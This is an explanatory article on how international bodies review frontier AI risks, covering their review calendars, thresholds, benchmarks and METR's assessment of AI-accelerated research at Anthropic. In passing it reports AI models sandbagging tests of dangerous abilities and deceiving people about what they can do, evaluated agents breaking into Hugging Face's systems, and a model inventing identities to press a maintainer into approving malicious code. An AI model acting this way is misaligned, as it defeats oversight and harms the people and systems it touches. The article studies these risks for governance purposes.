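# Early Warning of Frontier AI Risks by International Bodies

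## What are an early-warning function and a standing review cycle?

Early warning of frontier AI risks means noticing that a very capable AI system has become dangerous, or soon will, and telling the people who can act while action still helps. Since 2023, governments have set up international bodies that assess advanced AI on a fixed timetable, an arrangement also used in climate science. One is a UN panel of 40 scientists and other experts. Another is a team that writes a yearly research synthesis that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Both describe the evidence and leave policy to governments.

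The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or the UN Panel, was published in July 2026 and describes an *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers need evidence before they make consequential decisions about AI, but the evidence lags behind the technology and may arrive too late to inform those decisions. The speed of AI adoption and progress makes this lag plausible. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and in one study that the Panel cites, the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

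The phrase predates the UN Panel. It appears in the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the synthesis that followed Bletchley (the Safety Report), which describes risks on both sides of the dilemma. A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while one that waits may be unprepared or find it too late to reduce the harm. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), adds that early measures can become entrenched even if they don't work.

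Early warning is one way to reduce the dilemma. The 2025 edition already mentioned systems that trigger particular safeguards when new evidence of risk appears. The UN Panel lists harder and more realistic tests, methods for looking inside a model, and measurement that continues after release as remedies, and calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". These remedies would all provide evidence sooner, but they would not help if a government had the evidence and did nothing.

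### What the reviews watch

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, answer scientific questions and do many other tasks. A model at the frontier this year will probably be well behind it next year, so a body that monitors frontier AI has to keep checking which models qualify.

An *AI agent* is a system that plans and acts towards a goal, using tools and with little human supervision. Developers build one by connecting a model to a memory, a web browser or a computer. An agent asked about a purchase can also make it, which leaves people fewer chances to step in before a mistake does damage.

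A *multimodal model* takes in or produces several kinds of data, such as text, images, sound and video. A user can show it a photograph and ask a question, or type a sentence and get a short video. The same technology can forge voices. The UN Panel describes automated phone calls that used a clone of a sitting head of state's voice to urge people not to vote in a primary election.

*AI tools for biology* are models trained on biological data to identify, sort or design biological material. AlphaFold, for example, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose agents can now operate some of these tools from plain-language instructions, which lets people without specialist training use them.

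### From signal to response

The idea of an early-warning system is well established in disaster work, where the hazards are floods, storms and famines. UNDRR's *early warning system*, a glossary entry from the UN's office for disaster risk reduction, lists four elements: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting of the hazard, communication of the warning by an official source, and preparedness to respond. If any one of these fails, or if they are poorly coordinated, the whole system can fail.

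For AI, the same idea works best as a chain of four steps. Someone *detects* a signal, which is evidence, such as a test result or an incident report, that may point to a new risk. Someone *assesses* whether the risk is real and how bad it could be. Someone *warns* those who can act. Then those people *respond*. The early-warning function is to complete the first three steps while a response can still reduce the harm, though the body that does this seldom controls the response.

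Suppose a company releases a model in January that can take over the pumps in a city's waterworks, and a criminal first tries this in July. Early warning could fail in four ways, each of which would let the attack stop the water. The company's testers might try the model only on office networks and never detect this ability. They might see the model reach a pump controller but record it as a fault in the simulator, which is a failure of assessment rather than detection. They might assess the risk correctly, but the company might send the result to a ministry that licenses AI products and doesn't know who runs the waterworks. Or all the country's waterworks might get the warning in April but lack the staff to take their pumps off the network.

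*Detection lag* is the time between the start of a dangerous development and its recognition by someone able to warn others. In the example, if the testers understand in March what they have seen, the lag is two months, and four months remain for everything else.

Real signals are rarely as clear as a moving pump. Researchers on business strategy have written since the 1970s about "weak signals", which are early and ambiguous hints of change. According to work cited in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (2026), people tend to overlook a signal, or fail to act on it, when it conflicts with their assumptions, their routines or the way they make decisions. This can break the chain at the first or second step, even when the organisation already has all the evidence it needs.

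Mehta (2026) argues in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that developers and outside researchers have built increasingly sophisticated tests for dangerous capabilities, but have done much less to ensure that a finding reaches the right defenders and leads to protective measures in time. This is an interpretation of the field rather than a measurement, but it suggests, as the disaster planners also insist, that the response must be prepared before the warning arrives. Mehta proposes assigning each type of threat to a working group in advance, with a written plan for who cuts off access and who informs whom.

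A chain can also fail by producing a *false alarm*, which is a warning of a danger that turns out not to exist or not to matter. A body that warns on weaker evidence will shorten its detection lag but issue more false alarms.

### What early warning is not

A forecast is a statement about what will probably happen. Early warning needs some forecasting, but UNISDR's *Basics of early warning*, an older guide from the same UN disaster office, describes it as "more than just a prediction". Torrential rain that would harm nobody in the middle of an ocean can kill a great many people in a shanty town below a stripped hillside, so a warning must also cover who is in the rain's path and what they can do. Likewise, it is a mistake to treat a curve of rising AI test scores as a warning.

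*Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) defines *horizon scanning* as a systematic search through many sources for early signs of important developments. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) notes that nobody can predict which new diseases will emerge; a scan can only pick up signs that threats or opportunities are likely to emerge. Scanning therefore provides input to the detection step and is most useful for dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for. It produces a list of developments that someone still has to investigate.

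Incident investigation examines how harm, or near-harm, came about. It becomes early warning when others who face the same danger learn of the findings before it harms them. The UN Panel's first *thematic brief*, a short assessment of one pressing issue, is a borderline case. It discusses an incident in summer 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the brief's press release, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel separated what the incident showed, which is investigation, from what the same mechanisms could lead to in more capable agents, which is warning.

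Verifying compliance means checking whether a company or country is keeping to the rules. The usual method is an audit, which Bengio and colleagues define as a formal review of conformity with standards, policies or procedures. A company can keep every rule while its new model is dangerous in a way the rule-makers did not foresee, or break a rule without creating any danger. (The UN Panel uses "AI verification" differently, to mean checking that a system functions as intended.) Audits may well turn up signals, but auditors work from a list of known requirements, which does not cover the dangers that most need early warning.

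### Calendar and trigger

A *standing review cycle* is an assessment that a permanent body must repeat at set intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A *trigger-based review* begins when something happens or when a measurement crosses a *threshold*, which is a level of capability or harm, set in advance, at which a stated action is required.

The first advantage of a fixed review schedule is that reviews take place even in quiet years. This matters because some harms never trigger an alarm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment where effects build up over time. One such harm is a slow loss of trust in what people see and hear. No single forged video marks the point at which this loss becomes serious, so a review triggered only by an event might never happen.

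Repeating a review also lets readers compare its findings over time. In *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, published by The Global Observatory, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University argues that the UN Panel should use a method it can repeat from year to year, because otherwise nobody can tell whether AI policy is having any effect. The editions must also cover the same subjects. The second edition of the Safety Report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, so it can't be compared with the first on those subjects.

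Changes in definitions also make assessments harder to compare. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", by which they meant AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In September, the UN Panel used the same term for a situation in which humans cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an AI system, and found no assurance that they can do so today. A reader comparing the two would think the situation had worsened sharply in seven months, but the difference comes partly from new evidence and partly from the wider definition.

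A standing review cycle also provides a forum on a date governments can plan around. The UN Panel's first report went to the inaugural *Global Dialogue*, the UN's periodic meeting of governments and others on AI governance, in Geneva in July 2026. Its next annual report is due to inform the second, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report*. Findings that arrive on this schedule can be presented to officials from many countries at once, an opportunity most urgent findings don't have.

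A fixed calendar doesn't let the Panel respond quickly to events. The Hugging Face breach happened in the summer, just after the first annual report. On a purely annual cycle, the Panel's assessment would have waited until the following May. Instead, the Panel released it as a thematic brief on 21 September, roughly eight months earlier, in an unedited advance version as world leaders gathered in New York. That timing depended on the Panel's own judgement. The General Assembly's resolution allows briefs between annual reports, and the Panel plans to issue them on pressing issues "as they arise", which leaves its members to decide what is pressing.

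A threshold removes some of that discretion. Fournier-Tombs gives the example of the international classification of food insecurity, in which intervention can begin once a country passes the second of five levels. AI companies have made similar *if-then commitments* to take a stated precaution if one of their models reaches a stated capability. Bengio and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an alert of this kind for chemical and biological risk in 2025, and that the company added safeguards.

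Thresholds depend on foresight, because nobody can set one for a danger that nobody has imagined. A developer who knows exactly where a threshold lies also has a reason to keep its test results just below it. A review triggered by an event doesn't require that foresight, but it can't start until the event happens. Scheduled reviews have different weaknesses, so the obvious course is to combine them with reviews triggered by thresholds or events, as Mehta does. In that proposal, a coordinator revises the categories of reportable danger at least once a year, with an emergency procedure for adding a category that can't wait. Routine safeguards follow recent trends, but a dangerous test result can tighten them immediately.

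### Two tests

A review meant to give early warning has to pass two tests. The first is timeliness, measured by how long people still have to reduce the harm when the warning reaches them. A prompt publication date can make a review seem more timely than it is. For example, the Safety Report of February 2026 drew on evidence published before December 2025, so even its newest evidence was about two months old at publication, and the developments behind that evidence were older still.

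The second test is whether governments act on the warning together. One government alone can protect some of its own people, but others can still build or release the same kind of system, and the failures of AI agents can cross borders. Separate responses may also produce *regulatory divergence*, in which countries adopt rules that conflict or are hard to reconcile. The UN Panel reports that some countries already have AI laws that fundamentally contradict one another, but it believes there is still time to agree on shared standards of evidence. Neither the Panel nor the Safety Report can pass this test alone, because neither tells governments what to do. Acting together does not require a world regulator. In banking, as Mehta points out, an international committee in Basel sets the standards and each country's supervisor applies them.

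## Which international bodies review frontier AI, and on what timetable?

The UN Panel and the Safety Report both provide regular public assessments of frontier AI worldwide. The European Union has a scientific panel with a narrower scope, but it can send a formal warning to a regulator. A network of government testing institutes compares methods, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, collects voluntary reports from AI companies on behalf of the G7. Nobody designed these arrangements as one system, and their schedules are only loosely aligned.

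### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly created the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Assembly's official record shows that the resolution passed without a vote. UN members had decided to set up such a panel a year earlier, in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact.

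The resolution requires the Panel to produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can tell governments that a safeguard fails but not which law to pass. It draws on existing research. The resolution does not give the Panel access to unreleased models or a right to question companies, and military AI is outside its scope. This exclusion is hard to apply because both armies and criminals can use a model that finds weaknesses in software.

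According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the Panel serves as an "early-warning system and evidence engine", but this phrase does not appear in the resolution that set out its mandate. The Panel and the UN Secretary-General have interpreted a mandate to summarise research as including early warning, and a government that disliked a warning could point out that this role is their interpretation.

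An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, and the Secretary-General chose 40 candidates. The rules excluded UN employees and allowed no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation, so the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, can have at most two members each. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must declare conflicts of interest throughout.

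Four of the UN AI Panel's 40 members have their main job at a large US technology company, Tony Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, doubts that the Panel can keep industry influence out. These members could help or hinder early warning, because people inside these companies tend to see new capabilities first but also have reasons to play them down.

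The consensus of August 2025 broke down on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the Panel's members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". By the UN's account, 117 countries voted for the list and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated. The Republic reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

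#### Independence and its price

Oweke compares the Panel with the UN's older scientific bodies on climate change and biodiversity, the IPCC and IPBES. Governments help to set the questions for both, review their drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. This takes time, and an assessment cycle lasts six to seven years at the IPCC and about three at IPBES. Governments have none of these roles in the UN Panel. Developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide its work, but richer countries fiercely opposed one.

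No government or UN office approves the UN Panel's findings, which saves years but also means that no government has endorsed them. A minister can therefore dismiss a finding as the opinion of 40 experts, but to reject a sentence in an IPCC summary, the minister would have to explain why their own delegation accepted it.

The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The UN says the secretariat supports the scientific work but does not direct it. According to Oweke, member states had meant to draw on AI expertise from across the UN and had not wanted to give that office the job, partly because UN bodies compete for mandates and money. The resolution provides no new budget. It asks the Secretary-General to find support "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions.

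The resolution also does not say how the Panel should draft a report, settle a disagreement or decide that a finding is solid enough to publish. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of member states makes such rules. On the day of the appointments, Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on their own rules and make them public. These rules matter most for an urgent warning, because the forty members can take several months to work out how to handle dissent in an annual report but would struggle to do so in the week after a serious incident.

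#### Speaking between reports

The resolution mentions thematic briefs in the same clause as the annual report but gives no dates for them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has taken this as permission to publish throughout the year.

It has used the freedom fairly often so far. The brief on the Hugging Face breach came out 82 days after the annual report. Another, on how countries can build their own AI capacity, was out by 20 November, when it appeared in the UN Innovation Network (UNIN) library as UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

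Capacity-building, which China had asked the Panel to treat as a "core issue", is not an emergency. But the brief also contains a safety finding that users can get around a model's protections more easily in some languages with little data, which a test in English would miss. A panel with members from every region may be better placed to notice such problems than a company in California.

The briefs are the Panel's fastest way to issue warnings, but Oweke notes that they undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

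The co-chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. These sessions are mainly for hearing governments' views, but the co-chairs could also raise a new danger there. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who co-chairs the Panel with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described it as "a body with a mandate, a timeline, and accountability to evidence" in a UN briefing for member states.

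#### The calendar, and who has to answer

In its first cycle, the panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its members were appointed. Governments then had five days before the two-day Global Dialogue opened on 6 July, which was probably too little time to change a national position. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) presented the July report as a foundation for its first comprehensive report, due in 2027, the year of the second Dialogue.

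No government has to respond to anything the Panel publishes. The Dialogue, which has no power to regulate or enforce, includes a presentation of the annual report and ends with a summary by its co-chairs.

The closest thing to a required response comes in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens that September.

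At the same review, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form. The current members' terms run until 11 February 2029, so governments could change or end the Panel's mandate more than a year before those terms expire. Members will presumably keep this in mind if they reach findings before the review that are unwelcome to governments.

### The Safety Report

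The Safety Report is older than the UN Panel but has a weaker legal basis. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 30 countries agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain, as the host, commissioned Bengio to lead it. According to the UK government's web page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an interim version came out in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul, and the first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, just before a summit in Paris. The second edition came out in February 2026, before the summit in India.

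No treaty or resolution requires a third Safety Report, so the report is not, strictly speaking, a standing review cycle. It has so far followed the schedule of a series of summits, each with a different host.

Britain agreed in 2025 to provide the secretariat until the participating countries chose a long-term international home. The arrangement looked much the same a year later, when staff of the UK AI Security Institute and of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, made up the secretariat of the second edition and the British Crown owned the copyright.

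The *International AI Safety Report* has a writing team of more than 30 members with full discretion over the content. Outside specialists review the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to an advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and companies and civil society organisations. The nominees give technical comments only. Where experts continue to disagree, the report's procedures allow the writers to note dissenting views. This is useful for a body that may have to warn before the evidence is complete, and the UN Panel's founding resolution has no equivalent rule.

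For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues had advisers from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. China nominated an adviser but the United States did not, so neither of the two global assessments has the backing of the government best placed to regulate most frontier developers. Bengio and colleagues do thank Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among their reviewers.

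#### Why the Key Updates began

During 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues concluded that one report a year was too slow because significant changes in AI can happen within months and sometimes weeks. In *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (2025), they introduced the Key Update, a shorter report on the most important developments between full editions.

The main example in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* was the reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl recalled that such models were new and of uncertain importance when the annual report's first edition came out in January 2025. By October, millions of people used them every day. Between January and August, the length of software and research tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 40 minutes to more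 than two hours.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. A purely annual report would not have covered these developments until February 2026.

The timing of the updates was less impressive than the reason for them. The first, on capabilities and risks, came out on 15 October 2025, after the series had published nothing for more than eight months. The second, on technical safeguards, followed on 25 November, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. Both came within four months of the next full edition. The updates also did not become regular straight away. The Australian government's *First key update* (2025), revised in June 2026, still listed only two.

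A Key Update has no fixed date or triggering threshold. Its writers decide when enough has changed to issue one. It is much like a thematic brief, except that the General Assembly has provided for the briefs in writing.

#### Two reports, one chair

The second edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The narrower scope is partly meant to complement the UN Panel, whose first report covered seven domains, including agriculture, culture and child safety. This division of labour is sensible, but the review that focuses on frontier risks has no guarantee of another edition. The UN Panel has a firm annual mandate, but has to spread its 40 members across nearly everything AI affects.

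Bengio chaired both editions of the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. This should help the two bodies avoid duplicating work. It also means that a government should not treat agreement between them as two wholly independent opinions, especially as both rely on published research.

### The European Union's qualified alerts

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains the only legal trigger among these arrangements. Article 68 required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to set up a scientific panel of experts who are independent of any AI provider. The Commission chooses the members and has capped their number at 60. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

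Under Article 90, as adopted in 2024, this panel can send the AI Office a *qualified alert*, a reasoned warning about a particular model. It may do so if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models that places extra duties on the developer. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough for this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

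The standard of proof is low, which suits early warning. The experts must give reasons for their suspicion, describe the facts and provide a contact at the company, but they do not have to show that anyone has been harmed. If the model from the earlier example that could control a city's water pumps were on sale in Europe, the panel could send an alert as soon as it had good grounds to suspect this ability, months before the criminal's first attempt.

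After an alert, the Commission must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it can demand documents from the company or evaluate the model itself. It can then ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 90 does not require the Commission to take any of these steps and sets no deadline for them. Still, an alert reaches an authority that can act on it, whereas the UN Panel and the Safety Report address governments in general.

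The European Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models only on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Act's scientific panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. He also informally reviewed the second Safety Report, another sign that this community is small.

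It is unclear whether the panel has sent an alert. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish alerts, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that none was sent. The Commission can also act without an alert, and Uuk reports that in November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Article 112 of the EU AI Act, in its 2024 version, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also report on the Act's system of supervision by August 2028 and evaluate the Act as a whole by August 2029, then repeat both every four years. These reviews assess the law rather than the technology. Several generations of models will be released and replaced within four years, and even the yearly review is more about uses such as recruitment or policing than about what frontier models can do.

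### Testing institutes and company reports

Several governments have institutes for testing advanced AI, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare test methods and run joint trials on the same models.

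The network is not required to produce regular assessments. Some of its members test models before release, so they may detect a danger earlier than any of the expert panels. But no treaty requires them to share their findings, so whether other countries are warned depends on the institute that found the danger, its government, and the institute's agreement with the company.

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme for the code, in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage risks. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, and they are meant to update their answers every year. The OECD publishes the reports but does not audit them. The reports can show that a company tests for dangerous capabilities, but they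 seldom include the latest results.

The OECD also collects reports of AI incidents and, with the Forecasting Research Institute, carried out the research behind the scenarios in the second Safety Report.

The United States helped to found the network and belongs to both the G7 and the OECD. A warning that needs American cooperation may therefore be easier to send through these looser arrangements than through the UN, although none of them has a procedure as clear as a thematic brief.

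### How the calendars fit together

| Body | Origin | Members | Regular output | Between regular outputs | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | UN General Assembly, August 2025 | 40 experts with three-year terms | Annual report: July 2026, then May 2027 | Thematic briefs at any time; up to two updates a year to the Assembly | None; the Global Dialogue discusses the annual report |
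| Safety Report | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Over 30 writers; advisers from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Editions in January 2025 and February 2026; no duty to continue | Key Updates, with no fixed interval | None |
| EU scientific panel | AI Act, 2024 | Up to 60 independent experts | Advice to the AI Office | Qualified alerts at any time | None, but the Commission may investigate and order measures |
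| Network of national institutes | Governments, 2024 | Government testing institutes | Joint tests, with no fixed assessment | Each member decides for itself | None |
| Hiroshima reporting scheme | G7, 2023; run by the OECD since 2025 | Companies that volunteer | Company reports, with yearly updates | Companies may submit reports at any time | None |

In 2026 the two global assessments came out five months apart, in February and July. The UN Panel's report will move to May in 2027, so if the next Safety Report appears in February again, governments will receive both within about three months and then wait about nine months for another. Spacing them six months apart would shorten the longest gap by a third at no extra cost, but the UN Panel's timing depends on the Global Dialogue, and the Safety Report's has depended on the summits.

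During the long gap, a warning from these expert bodies would have to be a thematic brief, a Key Update or a qualified alert. Someone has to decide to issue any of these, even when a test result has crossed a threshold.

Only the qualified alert can lead to legal measures, and its reach is limited because the AI Act covers models on the EU market and exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Yet the breach at Hugging Face began while OpenAI was evaluating its agents, so serious harm can start at a stage the Act largely does not cover.

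Finland and Norway are leading an initiative for an international organisation to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed it and the EU supports it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance.

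## What evidence can these bodies see?

The UN Panel and the Safety Report rely on published research, so warning signs usually reach them only after a company, a government institute or a journalist has made them public. A warning sign may first appear in benchmark scores, a developer's safety report, a government test, an incident report, an incident database, usage data or the judgement of experts. Companies have much of this evidence first, and the evidence that reaches international bodies quickly tends to be the least informative about danger.

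### Published benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a standard set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. Anyone can read a published score on the day it appears, so benchmark scores are the quickest and cheapest evidence an international body gets. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI opened its findings in July 2026 with three benchmarks. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The best scores on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, had risen from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, they had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88%.

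These scores also show why benchmarks become less useful as models improve. When the best models score 95% on a test, only five points remain, so the test can't distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one.

The Panel lists this kind of saturation as one of six measurement problems. Developers have information about their systems that nobody else has, they design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, so its score is a poor guide to how it would handle new questions. Some models deceive people about what they know or can do. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and then underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, either because a person told them to or of their own accord. Finally, researchers lack good methods for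 testing agents that use tools over long periods, or groups of agents that interact.

Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is, which can cause a false alarm. Saturation and deliberate underperformance hide ability, which delays or prevents a warning. An international body that sees only the final score can't tell whether it overstates or understates the model's ability. Researchers increasingly keep their test questions private to prevent memorisation, but then the Panel can't inspect the questions either.

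### What developers report about themselves

Developers publish safety reports when they release a model and sometimes between releases. These reports contain results that no outsider could produce, and an international body can read them as soon as they are published. But developers choose what goes into the public version. They also set the level of risk at which they will restrict a model, and the Panel notes that no outside party verifies these limits.

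METR, a US nonprofit that tests frontier models, has checked several such reports from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered, among other things, the danger that AI would automate AI research. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about this danger. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

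Readers could not see much of the other evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had used internal tests and monitoring to look for signs that research was speeding up, but had published only summaries. In February, an international panel could have either taken the conclusion on trust or left it out. METR's criticism came about three months later.

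### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got much closer to the evidence that autumn. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's online summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

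METR's staff saw data on training methods and computing power, test scores for internal models, Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of this access as "unprecedented". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

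METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

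Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

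The main evidence that remained public was an index combining the results of many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. An outsider with only these figures could argue that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled.

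*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates what a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, so if only the methods have sped up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Better methods require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives these two equal weight, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra then adjusts for good ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at a factor of about ten. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12, which is fairly close, but each step of the estimate adds an assumption that might have been testable with the redacted data.

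The process had other weak points. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Evaluators that depend on companies' invitations therefore have an incentive to soften their criticism, even if they don't act on it.

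#### A threshold and a delay

The same access let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

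Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in private. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been true, but it gave readers little indication of how close the company was to two.

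METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, 113 days later. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

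Slow detection probably explains less than half of those 113 days, because Anthropic's staff had recognised the possibility by August. Most of the delay came between the company's private assessment and a public warning.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

More than two dozen people told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some people at the companies and elsewhere are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases.

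The sources are anonymous and didn't measure the gap, so the report can't show how far the public evidence lags. But Anthropic's data suggest that the gap matters. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change in the pace of progress. That reading doesn't fit the data once internal models are included. When Anthropic added its latest internal models, the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

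A review of public models cannot cover unreleased ones. If companies stop releasing their best models, outside researchers can't benchmark them and public users can't discover problems with them. Unreleased models can still do harm. Mills attributes the Hugging Face breach to them, and Anthropic told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Government institutes can test some of these models if the company agrees, but an international body sees the results only if the institute or the company publishes them, which may take months or never happen. In an item listed by Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, its model Claude Mythos 5 had invented identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

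Information can also reach these bodies less formally, through the evaluators. METR works with the UK institute and gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office, so both can draw on its general expertise, though presumably not on evidence that a company has redacted.

### Incident reports

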